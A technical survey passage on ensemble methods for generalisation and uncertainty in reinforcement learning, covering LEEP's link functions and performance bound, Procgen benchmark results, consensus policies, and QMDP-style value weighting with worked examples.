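Later work has not shown that more independent members are always better. *RE-SAC* (2026), a study of bus fleet control, also tested value ensembles in four simulated-robot environments. It reports that shared-minimum targets gave the lowest value error in three of them, while a more independent version had less accurate but more diverse members. The shared version was run with only one random seed. The comparison also scored only the member closest to the true return in each state, so it measures the best member's accuracy rather than whether the spread between members was a useful warning.

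Independent targets carry uncertainty through time but don't create it. Ghasemipour and colleagues' ensemble members differed only in their initial weights, and the penalty in their formula depends only on those weights and the data. Its scale is as arbitrary as in Young's linear case, so they had to tune how heavily to weight it. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual Bayesian interpretation of such ensembles, in which members predict similar values where data are plentiful and diverse values where they are scarce. *UNIQ* (2026) adopts this interpretation but adds a calibration step because the scale of the disagreement varies from task to task.

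### What diversity costs

Making members more different can make each of them worse. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024), Lin, D'Oro and colleagues compared ensembles of ten agents with a single agent that had the same amount of data, on 55 Atari games and four simulated-robot tasks. The ten agents took turns acting, one per episode, and all learned from the pooled data. They report that individual members did worse than the single agent in most of the games and in three of the four robot tasks.

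Their explanation is that each member generates only a tenth of its own training data and learns poorly from the data the other members generate. To test this, they trained two agents on identical data, with one acting in 90% of the episodes and the other in 10%. The second agent did much worse than the first, and the gap was about as large as the one between an ensemble member and a single agent.

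Combining the members by majority vote, or by averaging their actions in the robot tasks, often but not always made up for their weaker individual performance. Earlier studies mostly reported only the combined score, which hid the problem. Sharing layers between members or using fewer members improved individual performance but also made the members more alike, so voting helped less. Lin and colleagues had more success with an extra task in which each network also predicts the other members' values, while its own value estimate and policy stay separate. On Humanoid, one of the robot tasks, this cut the gap between a member and a single agent from roughly 3,000 points to around 500.

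The harm comes from learning on other agents' data, so it doesn't affect every diverse ensemble. In Ghosh and colleagues' ensemble, each member collects its own data in its own levels. The drawback is that each member trains on fewer levels and for fewer steps.

Another approach is to reward diversity directly. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Applicable Reinforcement Learning*, train $K$ policies on data that their average policy collects, which tends to make them all converge on the same behaviour. To prevent this, they add a penalty for overlap between the members' action probabilities:

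$$L_d = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\sum_a \pi_i(a\mid s)\,\pi_j(a\mid s).$$

With two actions, two members that both choose the first with probability 0.9 have an overlap of $0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$. If one of them switches to choosing the second action with probability 0.9, the overlap falls to 0.18.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on grid worlds, Atari games and financial trading, and found that the penalty improved generalisation. But it does not measure uncertainty. It is highest when all members are certain of the same action, including in familiar states where that action is the only correct one. The ordinary training objective pushes back, and a weight chosen by the designer decides the balance. Disagreement that comes from this penalty is no evidence that the data leave a question open. The penalty can usefully keep members from collapsing into one policy, but the robot should not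 read the resulting spread as a probability. (Ghosh and colleagues do the reverse and penalise disagreement, so that one policy can imitate all the members.)

### Whether disagreement tracks real error

Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested whether ensemble disagreement is high on unfamiliar inputs and whether it is high where the prediction is wrong. They used eight standard regression datasets. For each split, they sorted the data by one input variable, removed the middle third from training and used it as the unfamiliar region. The bootstrapped ensemble had ten networks with different initial parameters and random weights on the training points. The other ensembles each had ten fixed prior functions.

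| Members | Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Correlation with real error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| Random-network priors | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Cosine priors, $\ell = 0.25$ | 0.844 | 0.176 |
| Cosine priors, $\ell = 0.5$ | 0.802 | 0.191 |

The middle column gives the probability that a poorly predicted unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. Cosine priors were clearly best on this measure. The plain bootstrapped ensemble was best at tracking error, but even its correlation with error was weak, at 0.304, and ranged from almost zero on one dataset to 0.617 on another.

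The test's design probably explains much of the split. The researchers trained each prior and its correction without the labels, so this uncertainty could reflect distance from the data but not how hard the labels were to predict. Distance was a better guide on an artificial task where the function was equally variable everywhere, and there cosine priors reached a correlation of 0.681, compared with 0.410 for the bootstrapped ensemble.

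Value learning added a failure of its own. When a network with a prior function learns from its own next-state estimate, the trainable part has to fit the reward

$$r + \gamma\,g(s',a') - g(s,a)$$

instead of $r$. If the prior is −0.5 at the current state and 0.8 at the next, a reward of 0 looks like 1.22 at $\gamma = 0.9$. An exact learner would compensate for this, but in practice the random terms disturbed the value estimates. In a test that froze a policy for balancing a pole on a cart and learned only its values, the uncertainty was nearly the same in states the policy visited often and in states it hardly ever reached. Training separate networks for the reward, for cancelling the prior and for passing the remainder through time made the uncertainty fall in familiar states and stay high elsewhere. Both versions still predicted values badly in some unfamiliar states. On a more complex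 running task, the separation improved both measures only when $\ell$ was at least 2.5.

When all the members have the same blind spot, their disagreement can stop tracking their error. Khan and Šiljak (2026) show this in *Nothing to Disagree About*. They trained three networks to predict what a camera would see as a robot pushed a block, and compared the networks' disagreement with the error in the block's position. The rank correlation was 0.56 one step ahead under familiar conditions, but fell to near chance over long predicted sequences.

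When they then made the floor slippery, the error in the block's position rose to 2.79 times its normal level, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its normal level. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. Changing the lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

Khan and Šiljak traced the failure to what the networks use as input. Each network receives the pusher's velocity as a number and makes little use of how the block responded to earlier pushes, which would reveal a change in friction. They concluded that a more diverse ensemble would not fix this, since none of its members would represent the change. The gap between the predicted and actual camera frames did roughly double on the slippery floor, but a robot can only measure that gap after it has acted.

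## Training policies jointly and merging their action probabilities

In the two-switch game, no rule for dividing probability between the two specialised members can make the agent stay. Joint training can, because it changes the members themselves. Ghosh and colleagues (2021) used this idea in their algorithm LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP). Each member learns in its own sample of the training levels, and a penalty keeps it close to the ensemble's merged policy. A rule called the link function combines the members' action probabilities into that policy.

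### A lower bound on the merged policy's return

Let $M_1,\dots,M_n$ be the sampled environments, $\pi_i$ the ensemble member trained in $M_i$, and $\pi$ the merged policy. The samples have equal weights, so the expected return of $\pi$ is the average of $J_{M_i}(\pi)$, its expected return in $M_i$, over the $n$ environments. The designer knows how well each $\pi_i$ does in $M_i$ and needs to know how much worse $\pi$ can do there.

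The performance difference lemma gives the exact difference. Write $Q_i(s,a)$ for the expected return in $M_i$ from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage $A_i(s,a)$ is $Q_i(s,a)$ minus the value of following $\pi$ from $s$ onward. Then

$$J_{M_i}(\pi_i) - J_{M_i}(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_i}\Big[\sum_a \pi_i(a\mid s)\,A_i(s,a)\Big],$$

where $d_i$ is the distribution of states that $\pi_i$ visits in $M_i$, with later visits discounted. The lemma holds because one can turn $\pi$ into $\pi_i$ one time step at a time, and each replacement changes the return by the advantage of the new action. In environment A of the two-switch game, if $\pi$ always stays, flipping switch 1 has an advantage of 1 at every step. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the lemma gives a difference of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, which is the specialist's whole return.

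Three facts turn the lemma into a bound:

- The advantages average to zero under $\pi$, so $\pi_i(a\mid s)$ in the sum can become $\pi_i(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)$ without changing the total.
- These differences in probability sum to zero, so the value of $s$, which is the same for every action, cancels, and $Q_i$ can replace $A_i$. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, $Q_i$ is at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in size.
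- Pinsker's inequality states that $\sum_a |p(a)-q(a)| \le \sqrt{2\,D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$. Here $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical and grows as they move apart.

Together they give the bound, after averaging over the members:

$$\frac1n\sum_i J_{M_i}(\pi)\;\ge\;\frac1n\sum_i J_{M_i}(\pi_i)\;-\;\frac{\sqrt2\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2\,n}\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_i}\Big[\sqrt{D_{KL}\big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)}\Big].$$

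A merged policy therefore does well if every member does well in its own environment and the merged policy imitates each member closely in the states that member visits. Good members alone are not enough. In the two-switch game, both members earn the maximum of 10, but no single memoryless policy can imitate both.

The bound is very weak as a numerical guarantee. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $r_{\max} = 1$, every return lies between −100 and 100. Suppose a member gives two actions probabilities of 0.5 each and the merged policy gives them 0.57 and 0.43, a KL divergence of about 0.01. If all members differ from the merged policy by this much in every state, the bound subtracts about 1,414 from their average return. The result is below the lowest possible return, so the bound guarantees nothing. Ghosh and colleagues write that they wanted a simple bound and did not look for the tightest one. It is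 mainly useful for choosing what to optimise.

### Why a strong enough penalty finds the optimum

The bound suggests training all the members together on its right-hand side. Let $f$ be the link function and $\alpha$ the weight of the penalty. The joint objective is

$$G(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)=\frac1n\sum_i J_{M_i}(\pi_i)-\alpha\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_i}\Big[\sqrt{D_{KL}\big(\pi_i\,\|\,f(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)\big)}\Big].$$

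Ghosh and colleagues prove that merging the members that maximise $G$ gives the best memoryless policy for the sampled environments, under two conditions. The link function must return $\pi$ when every member is $\pi$, and $\alpha$ must be at least $\sqrt2\,r_{\max}/((1-\gamma)^2 n)$.

With $\alpha$ this large, the lower bound implies that $G$ never exceeds the return of the merged policy. If every member is a copy of $\pi^\circ$, the best memoryless policy for the sampled environments, then the link function outputs $\pi^\circ$ and the penalty is zero, so $G$ equals the return of $\pi^\circ$. The maximum of $G$ is at least this value, so the members that maximise $G$ merge into a policy whose return is at least that of $\pi^\circ$, which is the highest return any memoryless policy can achieve.

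In the two-switch game, merging the two specialists gives a policy that flips each switch half the time. Each specialist has a KL divergence of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ from the merged policy, with a square root of 0.83. With the penalty, the specialists' objective is therefore $10 - 1.67\alpha$, while two members that always stay score 0. At $\alpha = 1$ the specialists score 8.3, so joint training would keep them even though their merged policy earns −5. Staying scores better once $\alpha$ exceeds about 6. The theorem's threshold for this game is 141, which is safe but far higher than necessary for staying to outscore the specialists.

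The theorem covers only memoryless policies. If the agent can see its rewards, the adaptive policy in this game earns 8.5, while joint training with any penalty leads at best to staying, which earns 0. In the guessing game, the theorem's optimum is the square-root rule, which makes 2.24 wrong guesses, while elimination makes 0.60. The same proof could use the whole history of the episode in place of the state, but every member would then need a memory, and LEEP's members see only the current image.

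### The algorithm step by step

LEEP replaces the theorem's objective with one that ordinary training software can handle. It runs as follows:

1. The designer supplies the training levels and the number of members. Ghosh and colleagues used four.
2. For each member, the algorithm draws a resampled set of levels.
3. It creates one policy network per member.
4. Each member plays levels picked at random from its own set, choosing its own actions.
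5. For every state the member visited, the algorithm computes the merged action probabilities from all four networks.
6. It changes the member's weights to reduce the loss $L_{RL}(\pi_i)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,f)\big]$, where $L_{RL}$ is the loss of an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
7. After many rounds of steps 4 to 6, it returns the merged policy, which chooses all the actions at test.

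For $L_{RL}$, Ghosh and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and limits how far one update can move the policy. They also kept PPO's usual entropy bonus, a small reward for randomness. The update in step 6 holds the merged probabilities fixed and moves the member towards them.

The LEEP members shared a single agent's budget of environment steps, so each member collected 4,096 steps before each round of updates, while the PPO agent collected 16,384. Each member got as many updates as the PPO agent, but each update was based on a quarter of the data. Each member also used its own GPU, and Ghosh and colleagues could not train more than four members without a serious slowdown.

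### How far the practice departs from the theorem

With a discount factor of 0.99, a maximum reward of 1 and four members, the theorem requires $\alpha$ to be at least

$$\frac{\sqrt2}{0.01^2\times 4}\approx 3{,}500.$$

Ghosh and colleagues use 1 in their experiments, which they chose after trying 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 on the game Maze. The mismatch grows quickly with the discount factor. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) lists a discount factor of 0.999 for its own PPO agents on Procgen, for which the formula gives about 350,000.

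LEEP also drops the square root. This matters most when the members almost agree, since a KL divergence of 0.01 has a square root of 0.1. Suppose all members follow the same randomised policy and one of them shifts a small probability $\varepsilon$ towards an action that is good in its own environment. Its return and the square-root penalty both rise in proportion to $\varepsilon$, so with a large enough weight the penalty always exceeds the gain. The plain KL penalty rises only with $\varepsilon^2$, so for small enough shifts the gain exceeds the penalty whatever the weight. LEEP's members therefore usually still disagree somewhat, even at the theorem's penalty weight.

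The update also uses a simplified gradient, which penalises a member for disagreeing in the states it has just visited but does not account for the chance that its current actions lead to states where the members will disagree later. Ghosh and colleagues note in their appendix that the update therefore does not exactly solve the stated problem, but they kept it because such one-step estimates tend to work better with PPO.

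Even an exact solution would not explain good results on new levels. Each sampled environment in LEEP is a set of training levels, so a policy's average return over the four samples is its return over the training levels, with some levels counted more often than others. A policy that has memorised every level is optimal by this measure, and four copies of it would satisfy the theorem. A single PPO agent is already trained to maximise nearly the same objective, so LEEP's advantage on new levels must come from something else, plausibly the overlap between the members' levels.

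Each level that one member trains on has a $0.633^3$, or about 25%, chance of being in all three other members' training sets, so about 75% of a member's levels are missing from at least one other member's set. If the member learns a trick that works only on one of these levels, a network that never trained on that level will probably not choose the same action, and the penalty discourages the trick. Both networks are likely to choose actions that follow from general skill, such as turning away from a dead end, so the penalty for those actions is small. This fits the purpose Ghosh and colleagues give for the method, which is to keep members from overfitting to individual levels, though the penalty can do this only while the members still differ.

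### Maximum or average

LEEP's link function takes the highest probability that any member gives to an action and rescales the results to sum to 1:

$$f(a\mid s)=\frac{\max_i \pi_i(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}\max_i \pi_i(a'\mid s)}.$$

Ghosh and colleagues call this rule optimistic because an action keeps substantial probability if at least one member gives it substantial probability. The obvious alternative is to average the members' probabilities. Both rules return $\pi$ when every member is $\pi$, so both are consistent with the theorem, and the choice between them matters only because members never agree completely in practice.

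Suppose four members choose among three actions, A, B and C. Three members give A a probability of 0.9, the fourth gives B a probability of 0.9, and each member gives 0.05 to each of its other two actions. The maximum rule takes the highest probability for each action, which is 0.9 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.05 for C, and divides it by their sum, 1.85. This gives A and B about 0.49 each and C about 0.03. Averaging gives A about 0.69, B about 0.26 and C 0.05.

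The maximum rule throws away the vote count. Whether this hurts depends on what happens after a mistake and on how far one can trust the vote. Let A and B be two directions in a maze, one of them correct, where a wrong choice leaves the agent in the same place to try again:

| Chance that A is correct | Average tries, maximum rule | Average tries, averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.06 | 1.69 |
| 75% | 2.06 | 2.04 |
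| 50% | 2.06 | 2.63 |

If the three-to-one vote matches the real odds, averaging and the maximum rule are almost equally good, just as sampling from the posterior was no faster than sampling uniformly in the guessing game. The maximum rule is better when the majority is less reliable than it looks, as it will be if the members share their errors. If the agent gets only one try and the odds are 75%, averaging is better because it picks the correct direction 58% of the time, compared with 49% for the maximum rule.

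During training, averaging also pushes the dissenting member toward the majority more strongly than the maximum rule does, even if the dissenter is correct. Under averaging, the dissenter's KL divergence from the merged policy is 0.98, compared with 0.16 for each member of the majority, so the penalty applies mainly to the dissenter. Under the maximum rule, all four members have the same divergence, 0.47.

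The maximum rule can make an action less likely even when every member favours it. Suppose all four choose A with probability 0.9, but each puts its remaining 0.1 on a different action. Averaging leaves A at 0.9. The maximum rule lowers it to $0.9/1.3$, or 0.69, because it keeps each member's 0.1 in full before normalising. Over ten such steps, the chance of taking the favoured action every time is 35% with averaging and 2.5% with the maximum rule. This matters less in a maze, where an agent can usually recover from a wrong step, than when dodging bullets, where it may not recover.

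A third possible rule averages the squares of the members' probabilities, takes the square root and rescales, which gives A 0.61 and B 0.35 in the example. This rule also returns $\pi$ when every member is $\pi$. At the 75% odds it needs 1.94 tries, fewer than either other rule, and when each member is certain of one label it matches the square-root rule of the guessing game. Ghosh and colleagues compared only the maximum and the average.

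The merging rule must be chosen more carefully when actions are continuous, such as a steering angle. *RELIEF* (2024), which applies LEEP to prompt tuning for graph data, uses both discrete and continuous actions, and merges the continuous ones by averaging the members' means. This is reasonable when the members' actions differ only slightly. But if half of them steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the average action steers into it.

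### Results on four Procgen games

Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on Maze, Heist, BigFish and Dodgeball, four games where earlier work had found a large gap between training and test scores. All agents trained on 200 levels, and the results are averages over five random seeds. LEEP had a clearly higher test return than PPO on Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. On BigFish their test returns were about equal, but LEEP's results varied less from seed to seed. LEEP had a smaller gap between training and test scores than PPO in all four games.

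The penalty may explain why LEEP avoided the PPO agent's decline on Maze with 50 training levels, since it discourages members from memorising levels.

The comparison with PPO changes several things at once, so Ghosh and colleagues also tested three variants on Maze and Heist, with these results on Maze:

- The ensemble without the penalty, whose mixture chose the actions, came between PPO and LEEP, so the penalty adds to the benefit of having several networks.
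- LEEP with averaging in place of the maximum did worse than LEEP with the maximum. Maze is a game where a wrong turn costs time but is rarely final, the case in which the maximum rule has the most to offer.
- Distral, an existing method for learning many tasks at once, did not generalise as well as LEEP, although it did speed up learning on the training levels.

Distral was a useful control because, like LEEP, it trains several policies with a penalty that pulls them together. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the difference in results to what each policy represents. In multi-task learning, each policy handles one task or a separate group of tasks, and sharing makes those tasks easier to solve. In LEEP, each policy represents a guess about the whole family of levels, and the penalty is there to make individual levels harder to exploit. The result shows that a penalty for disagreement is not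 enough by itself, but it doesn't show which of the differences between the two methods matters.

### Sixteen games, and a different picture

Zisselman and colleagues later ran LEEP on all 16 Procgen games as a baseline for their own method, which explores when ensemble members disagree. They trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps and averaged the results over ten seeds. They used the original code, corresponded with its developers about the settings, and used the published score wherever they could not reproduce it. LEEP beat PPO's test score in only three games: Maze, Heist and BigFish. In several others it hardly learned to play. The last column of the table gives the score that Procgen's standard normalisation treats as trivial.

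| Game | PPO, training | PPO, test | LEEP, training | LEEP, test | Trivial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 5 |
| Heist | 6.1 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| BigFish | 8.9 | 2.9 | 8.9 | 4.9 | 1 |
| FruitBot | 28.8 | 26.2 | 17.4 | 16.4 | −1.5 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 | 24.9 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| BossFight | 8.0 | 7.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Miner | 11.3 | 7.8 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

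In Maze, where an agent earns 10 for reaching the goal, LEEP solves 66% of new levels and PPO solves 56%. In StarPilot, a shooting game, LEEP's test score is about an eighth of PPO's. LEEP still has the smaller generalisation gap there, 2.1 points against 4.1, because an agent that has learned very little has a low training score, which can't fall far on new levels. A small gap is therefore a good sign only if the training score is also good.

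The low training scores suggest that the members were undertrained. A failure to generalise would leave the training score high and lower only the test score, as happens to PPO on Heist. The four members split 25 million steps, so each got only 6.25 million. Ghosh and colleagues trained for about twice as long.

Zisselman and colleagues repeated ten of the games with 50 million steps, and the extra training helped in some of them. On Dodgeball, LEEP's training score rose from 3.3 to 6.2 and its test score from 1.9 to 4.6, above PPO's 3.7. At this budget LEEP beat PPO on Jumper and all four of the games that Ghosh and colleagues had chosen, so the original results hold when the training budget is similar.

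On Miner, however, LEEP's training score was 1.9 at both budgets, while PPO reached 12.9 with the larger one. Each member may need more than 12.5 million steps, but the lack of improvement when the data doubled suggests another obstacle. The penalty weight may be the cause, since Ghosh and colleagues tuned it only on Maze. Another possible cause is the maximum rule, which gives every member's stray actions their full weight and could hurt play in games that need long sequences of precise moves. Nobody has published experiments that would distinguish these explanations, such as running LEEP on Miner with a smaller penalty or with averaging. StarPilot, FruitBot and BossFight were not among the ten games, so it is unknown whether longer training would help LEEP there.

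More than half of LEEP's advantage over PPO in Maze may come from acting randomly when ensemble members disagree, rather than from joint training. Zisselman and colleagues trained an ensemble without any penalty and had it take a random action whenever too few members agreed. It scored 6.2 on new mazes, compared with 5.6 for PPO and 6.6 for LEEP. The comparison is rough because the two ensembles also differed in size and training data.

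### Reaching agreement through shared data

A year before LEEP, Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, combined policies trained on different levels by averaging their action probabilities instead of taking the maximum. They were concerned about speed-running, where a player who has memorised a level takes a running jump without looking because the landing spot is known to be safe. Maximising reward on a fixed set of levels gives an agent the same incentive, but the habit is harmful in a new level.

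Bertran and colleagues divided 500 levels of CoinRun, a platform game with a coin at the end of each level, into subsets for ten policies. All ten share the layers that process the images and the history of the episode, so unlike LEEP's members, they have a memory. Each also has its own small output layer, trained only on its subset. The average of the ten, which they call the consensus policy, collects all the training data and acts in new levels.

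This last choice serves the same purpose as LEEP's penalty. Suppose one of ten policies has learned that a blind jump is safe in a certain level, and the other nine never jump there. The consensus policy then jumps 10% of the time. If the fast route needs five such jumps, the agent completes it in one episode out of 100,000, so the policy that learned to jump gets almost no data in which the route succeeds. Most of the ten policies learn a jump that works across many levels, so the consensus policy still makes that jump often.

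Each policy must learn from actions chosen by the consensus policy, so the algorithm reweights the data. If the consensus policy takes an action with probability 0.5 and a member policy would have taken it with probability 0.8, that action gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 when training that member. Bertran and colleagues limit these weights because the product of many such ratios can become very large.

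After 256 million frames, the average returns out of a possible 10 were:

| Agent | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 9.74 | 7.47 |
| With a penalty on large weights | 9.56 | 7.49 |
| With that penalty and random image patches blanked out | 9.36 | 7.99 |
| Consensus ensemble | 9.54 | 8.23 |
| Unlimited training levels | 9.14 | 9.05 |

The ensemble makes up about half the performance gap between the standard agent and one with unlimited levels. It also uses the penalty on large weights, so the fairest single comparison is with the agent in the second row, which it beats by 0.74. It beats the agent trained on partly blanked images by only 0.24, and the reported margins of error, 0.18 and 0.20, overlap.

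To test the role of data collection, Bertran and colleagues trained the same kind of ensemble but let each policy collect the data for its own subset. This version did worse on new levels, and its policies agreed less with their own average. The result is compatible with Lin and colleagues' finding that ensemble members learn poorly from data that other members generate, because Lin and colleagues scored agents in the same games the agents had trained on. In that setting, data tailored to each member's own behaviour is an advantage. When agents are tested on new levels, part of what they have learned from such data is how to exploit levels they will never see again.

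## Weighting value functions by what the episode reveals

LEEP and the consensus policy weight every ensemble member equally throughout an episode. They also merge only action probabilities, so they can't select an action that every member rejects. An ensemble of value networks contains more information, because each network estimates the return from every action, including actions that are poor choices in its own candidate environment. A designer can combine these estimates with fixed weights, or update the weights during the episode to favor the members that predict well.

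### Averaging the members' values

The simplest rule averages the members' values for each action and takes the action with the highest average:

$$\arg\max_a \sum_k b_k\,Q^*_k(s,a).$$

Here $b_k$ is the weight on candidate environment $k$, and $Q^*_k(s,a)$ is the return in that environment from taking action $a$ and then following that environment's optimal policy. *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995) introduced this rule, called QMDP, for problems where the state is partly hidden.

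QMDP solves the robot zookeeper's problem, which no mixture of map-reading policies could. Each plan counts as a single action here. For example, three of four ensemble members might read a new map as pointing to the left enclosure and one as pointing to the right. Going left then has a value of 1 under three members and 0 under the fourth, for an average of 0.75, while going right averages 0.25. Peeking has a value of 0.95 under all four, so the robot peeks, even though each member assigns a higher value to one of the enclosures.

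In the two-switch game, the same rule fails completely. At $\gamma = 0.9$ an agent that knows its environment can earn 10, so the rule computes the following values:

| Action | Value in A | Value in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$ | 9 | 9 |
| Flip switch 1 | $1 + 9 = 10$ | $-2 + 9 = 7$ | 8.5 |
| Flip switch 2 | 7 | 10 | 8.5 |

The agent stays. Staying reveals nothing, so the calculation is the same at the next step and the agent stays again. It earns 0 forever, while the best policy earns 8.5.

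The 9 is wrong because the agent can collect 10 from the second step on only if it knows by then which environment it is in. QMDP values every action as if it removed all uncertainty after one step. A flip does, since the first reward identifies the environment, so 8.5 is the correct value. Staying does not, and an agent that stays once and then plays as well as possible gets only 7.65. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that QMDP never underestimates the best achievable value. Overestimating all actions equally would do no harm, but here QMDP overestimates only staying, the useless action.

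*Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (Krale, Koops et al., 2025) uses a similar example. An agent is in one of two hidden states, each with probability 0.5. It can guess the state, which ends the game and earns a reward of 1 if the guess is right, or wait, which earns no reward and reveals nothing. Guessing has an expected reward of 0.5. At $\gamma = 0.9$, QMDP assigns waiting a value of 0.9, so the agent never guesses.

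Looking one step further ahead sometimes corrects the error. The agent works out how each action would change its belief and applies the averages to the new belief. In the two-switch game, staying leaves the belief unchanged, so its value becomes $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$, less than the 8.5 for a flip. In Krale and colleagues' game, each extra step of lookahead only multiplies the value of waiting by another 0.9, and it takes six steps to bring that value below 0.5. Lookahead also requires the probability of each possible observation in each candidate environment, which a set of value estimates does not supply.

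Littman and colleagues remarked that an agent using QMDP may never choose an action whose purpose is to gather information. The 2011 paper adds that this is not always true. In the zookeeper example, the agent chooses to peek because peeking has a high value in every candidate environment, even though QMDP assigns no value to the information itself.

### The lowest value, or one member at random

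A more cautious approach is to rate each action by its lowest value across the ensemble members. SAC-N, an offline algorithm, does this with $N$ value networks. This makes the problem worse in the two-switch game, because each switch now scores 7 while staying scores 9.

Part of the problem is that the minimum treats each action separately. Switch 1 scores 7 because of environment B and switch 2 scores 7 because of environment A, but the agent cannot be in both. If it tossed a coin between the switches, its value by the table above would be 8.5 in either environment. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generalises SAC-N in a way that can account for this. It treats each network's values for all the actions as one scenario, and builds sets of plausible value vectors from the scenarios. Taking the worst case over whole vectors keeps the link between actions, which is lost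 when each action is minimised separately. The agent here would still choose to stay still, because that scores 9 and the coin toss scores 8.5.

The designer can also use Thompson sampling, where the agent picks one member at random and takes the action with the highest value under that member. This has the opposite strengths. In the two-switch game it earns the full 8.5 if the agent redraws the member after each reward, using updated weights, but it never makes the zookeeper peek.

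| Rule | Two-switch game, equal weights throughout | Two-switch game, weights updated | Otters found when members split evenly between two enclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average value | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| Highest minimum value | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| One random member | −5 | 8.5 | 50% |

The average and the minimum lead to different actions when the members nearly agree. If the map points left according to 99 of 100 members, going left has an average value of 0.99, so the averaging robot follows the map. The minimum value of going left is still 0, so the cautious robot peeks.

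None of the three rules handles both games. To handle both, an agent needs to value actions for what they reveal and hedge when it can't find out more.

### Why the weights should change during the episode

The city example from the opening section shows how much time an agent can save by updating its belief as it drives. Suppose the main road takes 30 minutes, and the side street takes 15 in light traffic and 60 in heavy traffic. Light and heavy traffic are equally likely. An agent that trusts its few quick trips on the side street averages 37.5 minutes there. A pessimistic agent avoids the side street because it has little data on it, and takes 30 minutes. An agent that enters the side street and turns back at the first corner if traffic is heavy, which adds 6 minutes to the main-road trip, averages $(15 + 36)/2 = 25.5$ minutes.

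In that example, pessimism is only slow. Ghosh and colleagues' 2022 paper on offline learning gives an example where it fails. An agent has to leave a room with four doors, three of them locked, and an image shows which one is open. If a deterministic memoryless policy misreads the image, the agent keeps trying the same locked door, and pessimism does not fix this.

Randomising helps a memoryless agent to escape, but Ghosh and colleagues show that it can still take far more steps than an adaptive agent. They construct a corridor with positions from $-n$ to $n$. The agent starts in the middle, receives a reward of $-1$ for every step, and can leave through only one of the two ends, without knowing which. An adaptive agent walks to one end and turns round if there is no exit, so it needs either $n$ or $3n$ steps, an average of $2n$. A memoryless agent cannot remember whether it has already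 tried one end, so it has to wander to be sure of reaching both. They prove that this takes at least $n^2/2$ steps on average. For $n = 100$, the adaptive agent averages 200 steps and the memoryless agent at least 5,000.

### From a posterior over environments to weighted values

Ghosh and colleagues designed APE-V (Adaptive Policies with Ensembles of Value Functions) to learn such behaviour from a fixed dataset. Its derivation starts with the relative belief. After a history $h$ of states, actions and rewards in the current episode, the relative belief in environment $M$ is

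$$b(h)(M) = \frac{P(M \mid h, D)}{P(M \mid D)},$$

the factor by which the episode has raised or lowered the probability of $M$. If a candidate had a probability of 0.2 after training and has 0.6 now, its relative belief is 3.

As in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, an optimal policy needs only the current state $s$ and the belief $b(h)$. This is enough because $P(M \mid D)$ stays fixed after training, and multiplying it by $b(h)(M)$ gives the current probability of each candidate $M$. The policy can therefore be an ordinary network $\pi(a \mid s, b)$ that takes the belief as an additional input.

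The same substitution gives the direction in which to improve it. After history $h$, the expected return from action $a$ is the average of its returns in the candidate environments, weighted by their current probabilities. Writing those probabilities as $b(h)(M)\,P(M \mid D)$ leads to the policy gradient

$$\nabla J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{h}\Big[\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s,b)}\;\mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[b(h)(M)\,Q^\pi_M(s,b,a)\big]\Big].$$

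Under this formula, the policy should shift probability towards actions with a high average value over the posterior, which gives the most weight to environments that the episode so far supports. Because only values appear in the formula, Ghosh and colleagues could replace the posterior over environments, which is very hard to represent, with a posterior over value functions, and approximate that with $n$ networks. The belief becomes a list of $n$ weights that sum to 1, each starting at $1/n$.

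This looks like QMDP with changing weights, but the values are different. QMDP uses the return of an agent that knows its environment from the next step on. $Q^\pi_M$ is the return that the actual policy $\pi$ will get in $M$, with whatever it will know by then. It satisfies the Bellman equation

$$Q^\pi_M(s,b,a) = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi_M(s',b',a')\big], \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s',b'),$$

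where the new belief $b'$ comes from Bayes' rule, $b'(M) \propto p_M(r,s' \mid s,a)\,b(M)$.

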